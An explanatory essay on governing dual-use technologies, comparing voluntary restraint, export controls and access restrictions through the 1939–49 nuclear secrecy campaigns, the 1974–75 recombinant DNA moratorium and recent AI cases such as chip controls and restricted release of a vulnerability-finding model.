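# Voluntary Restraint and State Restriction as Ways to Govern Dual-Use AI

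## Three ways to hold back a dual-use technology, and how to judge them

A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or harmful ones. Scientists, companies and governments have often tried to prevent the harmful uses while preserving the useful ones, mainly in three ways. Researchers or companies may restrain themselves, a state may control exports, or the operator of a finished system may deny some people access to it. Since 2022, developers and governments have applied all three to artificial intelligence (AI) at once.

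The earliest case is that of the nuclear physicists who withheld their results in 1939. Later cases are biologists' moratoria (agreed temporary halts to a defined kind of work), US controls on encryption, and Western controls on computers for the Soviet bloc. Four more recent cases concern AI: US chip controls against China, developers' safety pledges, the limits companies set on who may use their models, and a US order of June 2026 restricting two models. These cases look so different that comparing them first requires some agreed terms.

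### What makes a technology dual-use

A camera drone can survey a farmer's field or spot targets for artillery, and an inspector looking at the parked machine may be unable to tell which job it does. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label alone does little to distinguish one technology from another. They therefore ask how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely armies and civilian industry use the technology. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, for example, but many military drones look just like civilian ones.

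Legal definitions of "dual-use" vary. European Union law covers items, including software, that can serve both civil and military purposes, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*. A US policy on pathogen research is broader and covers work that might affect public health, crops or the environment, according to *Double-edged tech* by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank. The broader sense suits AI better, since much of the worry about AI concerns criminals and terrorists as well as armies. CFG found that governments in 2024 did not agree on whether advanced AI is dual-use at all. A 2023 US executive order had applied the term to general-purpose models, but the EU's AI Act does not use it.

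Finding flaws in software is a good example of a dual-use AI skill. In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic gave a group of large firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at the time). Anthropic had not trained it to find flaws, but the skill came with better reasoning about code. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how the model reads a program, guesses where it might fail, tests those guesses, and returns a report with a working exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in). The same report can help a defender fix the program or an attacker break into it.

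Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more varies by setting. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had seven AI systems attack and repair software in five test environments whose flaws had no published fix. The systems scored higher at repair in two environments and higher at attack in the other three. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the balance also depends in part on who gets the model. Anyone trying to hold the technology back can therefore try to shift that balance by controlling access.

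### The three mechanisms

| | Voluntary restraint | Export control | Access restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Researchers or companies | A government | The company that runs the system, or a government |
| Whom it binds | Those who agree to it | Anyone within reach of that government's law | Would-be users |
| What it withholds | Mostly knowledge, or the work itself | Mostly equipment, but also software and knowledge | Use of a finished system |
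| What a breach costs | Standing among colleagues or customers | Fines, prison, exclusion from trade | The account; legal penalties if a government made the rule |

Voluntary restraint means that researchers or companies choose to withhold, delay or limit work or its release when no law requires them to. Only other people in the field enforce it. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that this can be enough where a profession agrees on the aim and where security or profit does not matter more to its members than their colleagues' approval. It does little to restrain people whose rewards come from outside the profession. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes, despite public warnings from the field and his own country's rules. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform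 AI Governance*, records that other researchers had known and had not stopped him. The Chinese state punished him with three years in prison.

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending goods, software or knowledge to certain countries or people without a government licence. EU rules also apply outside trade, so a researcher who emails a controlled file abroad, or carries it there in hand luggage, is exporting it. US law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export".

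Breaking US export rules can bring much heavier penalties than disapproval from peers. A criminal violation can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to *Penalties*, a page from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the rules. Civil fines can reach the greater of $374,474 or twice the value of the deal. BIS can also bar an offender from export transactions, and other firms may then not take part in such deals with it. BIS reported about $324 million in penalties for 2025, up from about $16 million the year before. Even so, a US enforcement official complained in 2026 that the fines are too small to deter violations, according to the Free Press Journal article *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*.

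Export controls work best on physical goods. Vermeer compared the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found physical assets far easier to govern than knowledge or code. Inspectors can weigh fissile material, but a secret cannot be taken back once it leaks. In AI, the nearest equivalent to fissile material is the specialised chip that supplies compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Data and algorithms are hard to control because they are so easy to copy.

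An access restriction is a rule, set by a company or a government, on who may use a finished system. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) was the first paper to set out the idea in full for AI. A developer can keep a model on its own servers and let people use it without letting them copy it. Shevlane argues for this approach because he considers withholding information too blunt. Researchers at Microsoft, worried about what their chatbot DialoGPT might say, released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate text unless they found a substitute for the missing code, which gave them the full chatbot. No partial disclosure would have allowed only the good uses. A developer that hosts the model can monitor its use, block users who break the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. It can do none of this with an open-weight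 model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

So far, developers have mostly made these decisions about their own products. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would have regulators make them instead. But company restrictions can already resemble export controls. Anthropic's terms exclude companies under majority Chinese ownership wherever they operate, and Mosk observes that such a private rule divides a strategic technology along geopolitical lines, just as an export control does.

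### Peer competitors and state competitors

How well each of these ways of holding back a technology works depends on the kind of competitor. A peer competitor is a rival laboratory or company that shares professional norms, journals, customers or a legal system. A state competitor is a rival government, or developers it can direct, that can work in secret and is not subject to a common authority.

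A peer has a reputation to lose, because colleagues referee its papers and customers can leave. It usually publishes, so a laboratory that holds back can soon see whether others are doing the same. Courts also have power over it, and Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that even countries far behind in AI can fine a company like Google a billion dollars.

Most of this does not apply to a state. Governments write national-security exemptions into their own rules and publish what suits them. Their scientists also cannot be counted on to put loyalty to their profession ahead of loyalty to their country. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect nationalism to win when the two conflict, and cite the workers of Vienna who marched for peace on May Day 1914, many of whom marched for war three months later.

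No court enforces an agreement between rival states, so each must find it worth keeping. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the problem into a model in which one state promises not to arm and may cheat in secret. Without inspections, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The cheat's effort costs k and succeeds with probability λ in a given period. Success is worth W to the cheat, compared with the V it would have if the deal collapsed. The left-hand side is the punishment. S is the surplus the deal creates over having no deal, which is the most the other side could offer as a reward and later take away. The cheat loses S if the effort succeeds, because the new weapon is then plain to see, or if the effort fails and foreign intelligence detects it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ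 discounts the future.

Letting inspectors in raises τ, but it also shows them where the country is weak. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq, which had no programme left to hide, obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use what inspectors saw to bring down the regime. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited the building of large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

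Vaynman and Volpe tested a related idea on 24 military technologies and found that agreements almost always failed when the military version was hard to tell from the civilian one and the technology was widely used. Their examples include drones and cyber weapons. A model that finds software flaws seems to belong in this group. Military and civilian nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but few industries depend on nuclear technology, so states could tolerate inspectors. Vaynman also argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), according to the New Books Network's summary, that a change of leader or domestic unrest can make agreements between adversaries more likely.

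Peers and state competitors can come from the same country. Soviet biologists who joined the consensus at a 1975 conference on gene splicing were acting as peers, while their government remained a state competitor. AI companies may move from one category to the other over time. Emery-Xu and colleagues saw an opportunity in private firms' lead in the field, because law binds firms in ways it does not bind states, but they added that states may catch up once they notice the gap.

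### Four meanings of "safer"

People who disagree about whether a restraint made anyone safer are often talking about different dangers. One is an accident, such as a modified microbe escaping from a laboratory. A second is misuse by third parties, meaning criminals, terrorists or anyone else outside the contest. A third is military use by the rival. The fourth is the pressure to cut corners, which arises when each developer fears that being careful will make it lose the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues class this as a structural risk, because it comes from the situation and can arise without anyone being careless or malicious. Their example is Google, which announced after the success of ChatGPT that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to accept.

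A measure can do well by one criterion and achieve nothing by another. A halt to risky experiments may prevent accidents without limiting a hostile army, while chip controls target that army but do not restrain a careless laboratory at home. Sometimes a measure improves one kind of safety at the expense of another. Vermeer finds that US limits on exporting strong encryption, meant to protect American intelligence gathering, also slowed the use of encryption at home and weakened American computer security. A measure's effect on the pressure to cut corners is the hardest to predict. A longer lead, meaning the number of months by which one developer or country reaches a capability before its rival, gives the leader time to be careful if it chooses, but the follower may conclude that it has no such time.

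Reducing the rival's military use also benefits only one side, so a Chinese planner would score the chip controls the opposite way. The two sides' interests overlap much more on the remaining three dangers, since microbes and malicious code can spread across borders.

### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to physicists in 1939 and to model developers in 2026.

1. Who complied?
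2. When did the rival get the technology anyway?
3. What did the restraining side do with the time it gained?
4. What harm did the restraint prevent, and what harm did it cause?
5. What did it cost?

The first question is mainly about those with the most to lose, because compliance by people who had nothing to give up is worth little. The second assumes that a rival usually obtains the technology eventually, so it covers how long the rival was delayed and how it got the technology. Inventing it independently escapes the control in a different way from stealing it or buying it through a third country. Delay is useful only if someone uses the time, so the third question covers what was done with it and whether that had the intended effect. Mosk, for example, could observe software makers publishing repairs for the flaws they found, but not whether their customers installed them. The losses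 to weigh include lost sales, abandoned research and damaged trust, which is slow to recover.

The fourth question is the hardest because answering it requires knowing what would have happened without the restraint. A rival that seems to have been delayed may have been slow for other reasons, such as a shortage of money or a mistake in its physics. Similarly, if biologists pause their experiments and no epidemic follows, the pause may have prevented one, or the experiments might not have caused one anyway.

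Forecasts from the time help a little in judging whether restrictions worked. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s; by Vermeer's count, ten states have ever acquired them. Treaties and export rules probably explain part of the difference, but Kennedy may also have been too pessimistic, and the two figures alone don't show how much each explanation accounts for.

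The known cases are also a skewed sample. Historians write more about weapons that were built than about projects that were considered and dropped, so restraint is probably more common than it looks. But people most readily give up what they do not much want. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute.

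Occasionally a restriction creates a comparison group. Anthropic's ban on Chinese and Russian firms predated Mythos Preview, so Mosk could compare firms that received the model with technology firms that were ineligible for it, before and after the launch. Relative to the excluded firms, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. This is better evidence than most of the older cases offer, but it has gaps. Anthropic picked the firms, Chinese companies work under different disclosure rules, and the count covers only published flaws. The comparison also measures only what access did for the firms that had it. It can't show what attackers would have done if Anthropic had released the model to everyone, which is the other half of the case for restriction.

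When there is no comparison group, the best evidence is the rival's own records of what its engineers knew, tried to buy and complained of lacking. The next best is timing. A programme that stalls when a control begins and recovers when it lapses is stronger evidence that the control worked than a programme that was slow throughout. Claims by the officials who imposed a restraint, or by the companies that lost sales to it, deserve the least weight, since both have reasons to exaggerate. Historians can read much of the files on the German bomb project and the Soviet computer industry, but outsiders have no such access to the files on China's AI programme.

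## Nuclear physicists withhold their results, 1939–1949

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, found that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process that physicists soon called fission. If each fission released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might release enough energy for a power station or a bomb.

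Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, had been looking for a nuclear chain reaction since 1933 and had taken out a secret British patent on the idea. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. His colleagues took little interest. The historian Alex Wellerstein suggests that their doubts were fair at the time, because the scheme relied on a reaction that nobody had yet observed (Grace, *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, 2014).

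### Szilard's campaign and the French refusal

Szilard was in New York when news of fission arrived in January 1939. He urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who had just left Fascist Italy. Fermi replied "Nuts!", according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), a history based on the physicists' papers and interviews with them. Fermi doubted that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, so he thought the cautious course was to play down the danger, while Szilard thought it was to assume the worst.

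On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was one of the few able to detect neutrons from fission. He warned that fission might lead to bombs and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie that he was studying fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy. The French had good reason to think Fermi would publish first. No cable came, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

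The Columbia group independently reached the same result and sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then persuaded a reluctant Fermi to have the journal hold them. When the French note appeared, Fermi thought there was nothing left to protect. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, and that number determines whether a chain reaction grows or dies out. He also expected silence to put pressure on Joliot-Curie, who would see no American results until he joined, while the Americans could go on reading French ones.

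Szilard and his friends then cabled Paris with a definite plan. Laboratories would keep sending papers to journals, so that each author had a dated claim to the discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in the United States, England, France and Denmark. Physicists would still get credit and see one another's work, the two things they most wanted from publication.

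Two prominent British physicists promptly promised support. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that anyone could keep such a secret from military experts, but he cooperated. A rival group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers. So did John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, whose office handled nearly all important American physics papers.

The French refused for several reasons, according to Weart. Joliot-Curie believed in open international science. He also feared that a less scrupulous group would publish first, which would make it harder for him to raise money for nuclear power. As far as the French knew, only two refugees loosely attached to Columbia were behind this unprecedented pact; a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. They also doubted that privately circulated manuscripts would stay out of German hands. An American news service had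 also wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced the same discovery. That group had actually seen a few neutrons that emerge seconds after fission, which cannot sustain a chain reaction.

On 7 April the French physicists sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which it printed on 22 April. The true figure is about 2.5. Physicists at Columbia had estimated about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible, while the French overestimate made the prospect look better than it was. After reading the paper, George Thomson warned the British government and began experiments. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the war office. State-supported research followed in both countries.

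Weart thinks the campaign came "within an inch of success". Even then, it might have delayed the German programme by only months, because Hahn and Strassmann's discovery was already public and two laboratories had found the neutrons within weeks of each other. But only a few laboratories could have done the experiment, and Szilard was asking for a delay just before a war. The attempt failed because the laboratories were competing, and they could keep a result from Germany only if each trusted the others to withhold it too.

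### The review committee of 1940

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American scientists continued. Szilard asked the new US government committee on uranium to address secrecy, but by April 1940 he had received only an admiral's suggestion that the physicists censor themselves.

He had already sent Tate a paper of his own in February, asking him not to print it yet. Its calculations suggested that a reactor would probably work. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

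In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a draft on uranium-238, the common form of the metal. Turner predicted that in a reactor it would absorb neutrons and become, in several steps, a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication.

Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley did not consult him. In the *Physical Review* of 15 June 1940 they reported making neptunium, the first step in Turner's sequence. They had been thinking about new elements and had not seen the connection with fission. Authors can withhold only results they recognise as dangerous. The protests, some from Britain, came after the issue was out.

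Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a review in which a subcommittee, rather than each author, decided whether a paper on fission should be published. He had proposed it within the National Research Council, a body linked to the National Academy of Sciences. The official US history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. Breit asked journal editors to send him every paper related to fission before printing it. His subcommittee circulated each one by post for comment, then cleared harmless papers and withheld sensitive ones, which only a limited number of researchers could read. Breit promised to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

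In an interview, *Gregory Breit* (Weart, 1975), Breit recalled that he had named the subcommittee after isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium, and had left Szilard off it because of "some prejudice" against him. Within weeks the subcommittee controlled publication on fission throughout the United States, without legal authority or government participation.

Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because Germany was defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, the head of McMillan and Abelson's laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Breit also had the backing of a scientific institution and needed the consent of only a few editors, whereas Szilard had needed every laboratory to agree. European journals had already stopped publishing on fission, so an American who waited ran less risk of losing credit to a foreign rival.

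The American committee had no say over what appeared abroad. Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, wondered whether he should publish a method for calculating critical mass, the smallest quantity of material that can sustain a chain reaction, and then did so. The historian David Holloway explains in *David Holloway’s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that two Soviet physicists used the method to estimate that a bomb would need only ten kilograms of uranium. The German invasion in 1941 interrupted their work before they could publish it.

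### Did the graphite secret matter?

The most famous withheld result concerns graphite. Neutrons leave a splitting nucleus at high speed, but slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that keeps a reactor running. As the neutrons slow down, uranium-238 absorbs many of them. A reactor running on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material whose light atoms slow neutrons through collisions without absorbing many. The two main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and was very scarce.

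To find out whether graphite would work, physicists measured how far neutrons spread through it before it absorbed them. They then calculated

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

Here σₐ is the absorption cross section, which measures how likely an atom is to absorb a neutron. Physicists express it as an area, here in millibarns. N is the number of atoms per unit of volume, L is the measured distance, and σₛ is the scattering cross section, which measures how likely a neutron is to bounce off an atom. If the value used for σₛ is too low, the calculated absorption will be too high.

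| Source of the figure | Absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Werner Heisenberg's prediction for carbon, 1939 | 3.0 |
| Anderson and Fermi's measurement for carbon, April 1940 | 3.0 |
| Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen's measurement for carbon, January 1941 | 7.5 |
| German estimate of the most a moderator could absorb | 7.8 |
| Modern simulation for carbon | 3.15 |

Anderson and Fermi's figure meant that graphite was promising as a moderator. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish it, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, eventually sided with Szilard, and Fermi kept the figure secret. Nine months later Bothe and Jensen tested the purest graphite that German industry made in quantity and measured an absorption cross-section of 9.2 millibarns. They burned a sample and attributed 1.7 millibarns to impurities in the ash and the remaining 7.5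 to carbon. Bothe concluded that graphite would not work with natural uranium. The German programme relied on heavy water instead and never had enough of it.

Weart wrote in 1976 that publication of the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) make a strong case against this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They translated the German reports and simulated Bothe's experiment with modern data. Both sides had used too low a scattering value, which put their results off by about a fifth, and Fermi's nearly perfect figure was almost certainly a lucky result of errors in his experiment. Bothe's main problem was boron in the graphite, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Much of the boron escapes when graphite burns, so testing the ash understated how much the graphite had contained. Fermi ran the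 same ash test in the same month and was just as puzzled.

If the American measurement had been published, Bothe would have learned that Heisenberg's prediction was right and that the extra absorption must come from impurities. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron by April 1941, only a year after the American measurement. The German army's review of February 1942 mentioned boron but still rejected graphite, on the grounds that purer carbon was practically impossible to make. The Germans thus rejected graphite even after learning most of what they could have learned from the American result.

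The Germans were also short of materials. Pure graphite requires pure coke, and the best came from petroleum. Germany stopped receiving American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steelmakers were short of every kind of coke. In the United States, physicists found an unusually clean coke from a Pennsylvania refinery, and the government put their orders ahead of all others. The manufacturers also ran their furnaces hotter and for longer. Park and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the gain in purity to the choice of coke and one-third to purification. Fermi's team used this graphite in the first reactor, which they started in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

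The German army reduced its support because it saw no use for the work in the foreseeable future. The remaining argument for secrecy is that good news about graphite in 1940 might have won the project a higher priority before the shortages worsened. That is possible, but more documents support the historians who emphasise resources. Holloway cites an estimate that the whole German project employed about 1,000 people. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg in 1942 what he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum.

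A British finding is a better candidate for a secret that mattered. In 1940, Peierls and Otto Frisch worked out that a bomb needed kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. A committee code-named MAUD confirmed this in July 1941. Its report reached Washington and Moscow but never Berlin, and Heisenberg was still confused about the quantity when he heard about Hiroshima. Holloway allows that Heisenberg may not have been trying very hard to find out. In any case, a government kept this secret rather than a committee of volunteers.

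### What Georgy Flerov noticed

Breit's committee could hide results from foreign readers, but not the fact that American physicists had stopped publishing them. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist training as an air force engineer, noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project, according to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. TIME reported during the war that American scientific bodies had publicly announced the censorship, and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

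Flerov's inference probably had only a small effect on the Soviet programme. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. The MAUD report had reached Moscow in October 1941, six months before Flerov wrote, and the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, had suspected it was a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after further intelligence, including reports of German work. He made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

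### From self-censorship to law and espionage

By the time Flerov wrote, the American government had taken over from the scientists who were voluntarily withholding their results. Wellerstein told Grace that individual self-censorship gave way to control by the journals, then to government secrecy under civilian scientists, and by 1943 to military secrecy. Even the military planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war.

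In March 1946 Tate forwarded for publication a group of the papers that Breit's committee had held back, although he expected some criticism, according to APS News (2024). But in August President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which gave a new commission power over "restricted data", a category covering the design and manufacture of atomic weapons and the production of the material for them. Violators could go to prison, whereas a physicist who ignored Breit in 1940 had risked the disapproval of colleagues. The law applied even to people who had never worked for the government. Officials last classified privately produced nuclear information in 2001, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

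Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, had warned Truman in September 1945 that this kind of secrecy would work badly. He argued that the government could not keep scientific secrets from the Soviet Union without also keeping them from most American scientists. He thought that, with spies at work, the Soviet Union would learn more from American research than Americans would from Soviet research.

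The Soviet Union already had the most important secret. In June 1945, more than a year before the Act, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He had also reported that plutonium undergoes spontaneous fission at a high rate, which Soviet physicists could not have measured because they had no plutonium. Because of this high rate, a bomb must compress the metal very fast with explosives. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, followed the American design. Vermeer notes that some American policymakers had expected their monopoly to last indefinitely.

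Historians still disagree about how much time espionage saved. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without it, but more slowly. They had to check everything Fuchs sent, because they could not be sure it was reliable. The hydrogen bomb supports his view. Holloway reports in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) that Fuchs's information on that weapon did not lead to a workable design, yet the Soviet Union tested an original design in 1953.

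Uranium was harder for the Soviet Union to obtain than knowledge of physics. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough ore. American troops had removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany due to pass to Soviet control. Soviet scientists found another 100 tons that the Americans had missed, and Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, estimated that it saved a year on his first reactor. Large deposits were found in the Soviet zone of Germany in 1946. Here too, a material was easier to withhold than knowledge, but only until the Soviet Union found its own supply.

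### The five questions

In 1939 the leading American and British physicists withheld their results, as did Bohr, but Joliot-Curie did not. In 1940 all American fission research came under Breit's review. Young scientists gave up the most, since they had no reputation to fall back on. Szilard had suggested compensating them from a special fund, but the government's uranium committee did not take up his plans.

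Germany never built a working reactor or a bomb. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, by combining its own research with stolen designs. Kurchatov had first aimed for 1947, and trouble producing plutonium caused part of the delay.

The physicists who withheld their results used the time to build the bomb. They stopped publishing but kept working, unlike the biologists who later adopted a moratorium on gene splicing. Breit himself left for other war research because he thought, correctly, that the bomb would come too late for the war in Europe.

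Physicists withheld their results to limit rivals' military use of them. There is little evidence that this did much to stop a German bomb, though it may have denied Germany an early reason to invest more. It did even less to hinder the Soviet Union, whose spies obtained better information than the journals would have printed. Secrecy also didn't ease the pressure to race. Fear of a German weapon had driven both the censorship and the American bomb project, and Vannevar Bush feared that continued secrecy would lead to a hidden arms race with the Soviet Union.

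Secrecy delayed public credit for some authors by up to six years. Restricted circulation also left the Allies dependent on a few officials to pass results on. When the MAUD report reached Washington in 1941, the chairman of the uranium committee did not pass it on, and a British visitor had to persuade Bush and others in person. The longest-lasting drawback is that the United States government still has the legal power to classify a private citizen's ideas.

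## Biologists' moratoria: gene splicing in 1974 and bird flu in 2012

In July 1974 eleven American biologists proposed that scientists everywhere put off certain experiments and debate the reasons in public. The physicists of 1940 had done roughly the reverse, continuing their research but hiding the results. The 1974 proposal concerned experiments with recombinant DNA, which biologists make by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. Bacteria that take in this DNA copy it each time they divide, and may use genes that came from a toad, a fly or a virus.

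### The Berg letter

The alarm began with a plan by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that most laboratories use and that also lives in the human gut. SV40 can make hamster cells grow out of control, and nobody knew whether it could cause cancer in people. In June 1971 Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory called Berg to ask why he wanted to do the experiment. Berg dismissed the worry, then talked it over with friends and dropped the experiment a few months later, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025).

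By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had spliced a gene for antibiotic resistance into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, and shown that it worked in *E. coli*. Other laboratories wrote to ask for plasmids, some for the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled in Time's *DOOMSDAY*. Scientists at a 1973 conference had already asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and the Academy's president asked Berg for help.

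Berg's committee published its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), in *Science* on 26 July. The members asked scientists worldwide to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One was giving a strain of bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that it did not already have. The other was joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked researchers only to think hard before splicing ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. The deferral would last until someone had assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. The committee also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and it called for an international meeting early in 1975.

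The committee acknowledged that it was judging potential rather than demonstrated risk, with few experimental data, and that some worthwhile experiments would be delayed or never happen. Many scientists protested, but everyone kept to the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. Full compliance is still believable, because a molecular biologist gained little from an experiment without publishing it, and publication would have exposed the breach.

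### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Most were molecular biologists, though the organisers admitted 16 journalists and invited a few outsiders. The lawyer Harold Green, in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking*, counts himself as one of five non-scientists. Agreement did not come easily. Cobb reports that two Nobel laureates, James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, opposed both the pause and any joint declaration, although Watson had signed the letter. The lawyers, by contrast, warned that if the scientists did not take the lead, less sympathetic people would, according to WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*.

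The organisers reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) that the conference had concluded most of the work should resume, behind barriers that matched the estimated risk as closely as possible.

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA of bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
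| Low | Joining DNA of species that do not normally swap genes | Restricted entry, safety cabinets, no pipetting by mouth |
| Moderate | Putting animal-virus or mammal DNA into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, weakened bacteria |
| High | Making organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust, tested weakened bacteria |
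| Too great for now | Cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, or toxin genes | Deferral |

Military laboratories had needed physical barriers first. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that American biosafety specialists first met in 1955, in classified sessions at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The newer idea was a biological barrier, meaning bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they could barely survive outside a laboratory. The participants expected these to reduce the hazard by many orders of magnitude, and agreed to give them to anyone who wanted them. They admitted that early estimates of risk would be largely intuitive, and planned to relax or tighten the rules as evidence came in.

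NIH turned this scheme into guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a physical level, from P1 to P4, and a biological level, from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 required a strain of which about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 also required feeding the bacteria to animals to confirm this survival rate. According to the National Library of Medicine, federal, state and local legislators proposed laws during the decade, but none passed. Within a few years most biologists had concluded from experience that the dangers were minimal, and NIH loosened the rules.

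### Why the pause held

The field was small, and its members talked often. Daniel Nathans, one of the signatories of the coming Berg letter, described it at a workshop in Ghent in May 1974, and David Baltimore did the same at Cold Spring Harbor soon afterwards. Two European listeners, Charles Weissmann and Lennart Philipson, promptly drafted an appeal to the European Molecular Biology Organization to take up the problem, and ten colleagues signed it, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Both men hoped to use gene splicing in their own work. Cohen and Boyer, who had invented much of the technique and stood to lose most from a delay, also signed the Berg letter, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes.

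A biologist who broke the moratorium would have had to deal with the same few people, who refereed papers, supplied plasmids and advised on grants. NIH paid for the vast majority of American work on recombinant DNA, so it could enforce its guidelines without a statute by withholding money. The pause was also short, at seven months, and the planned conference gave researchers a date to wait for. In a case study of the conference, Grace considers further pressures, including legal liability and the threat of legislation.

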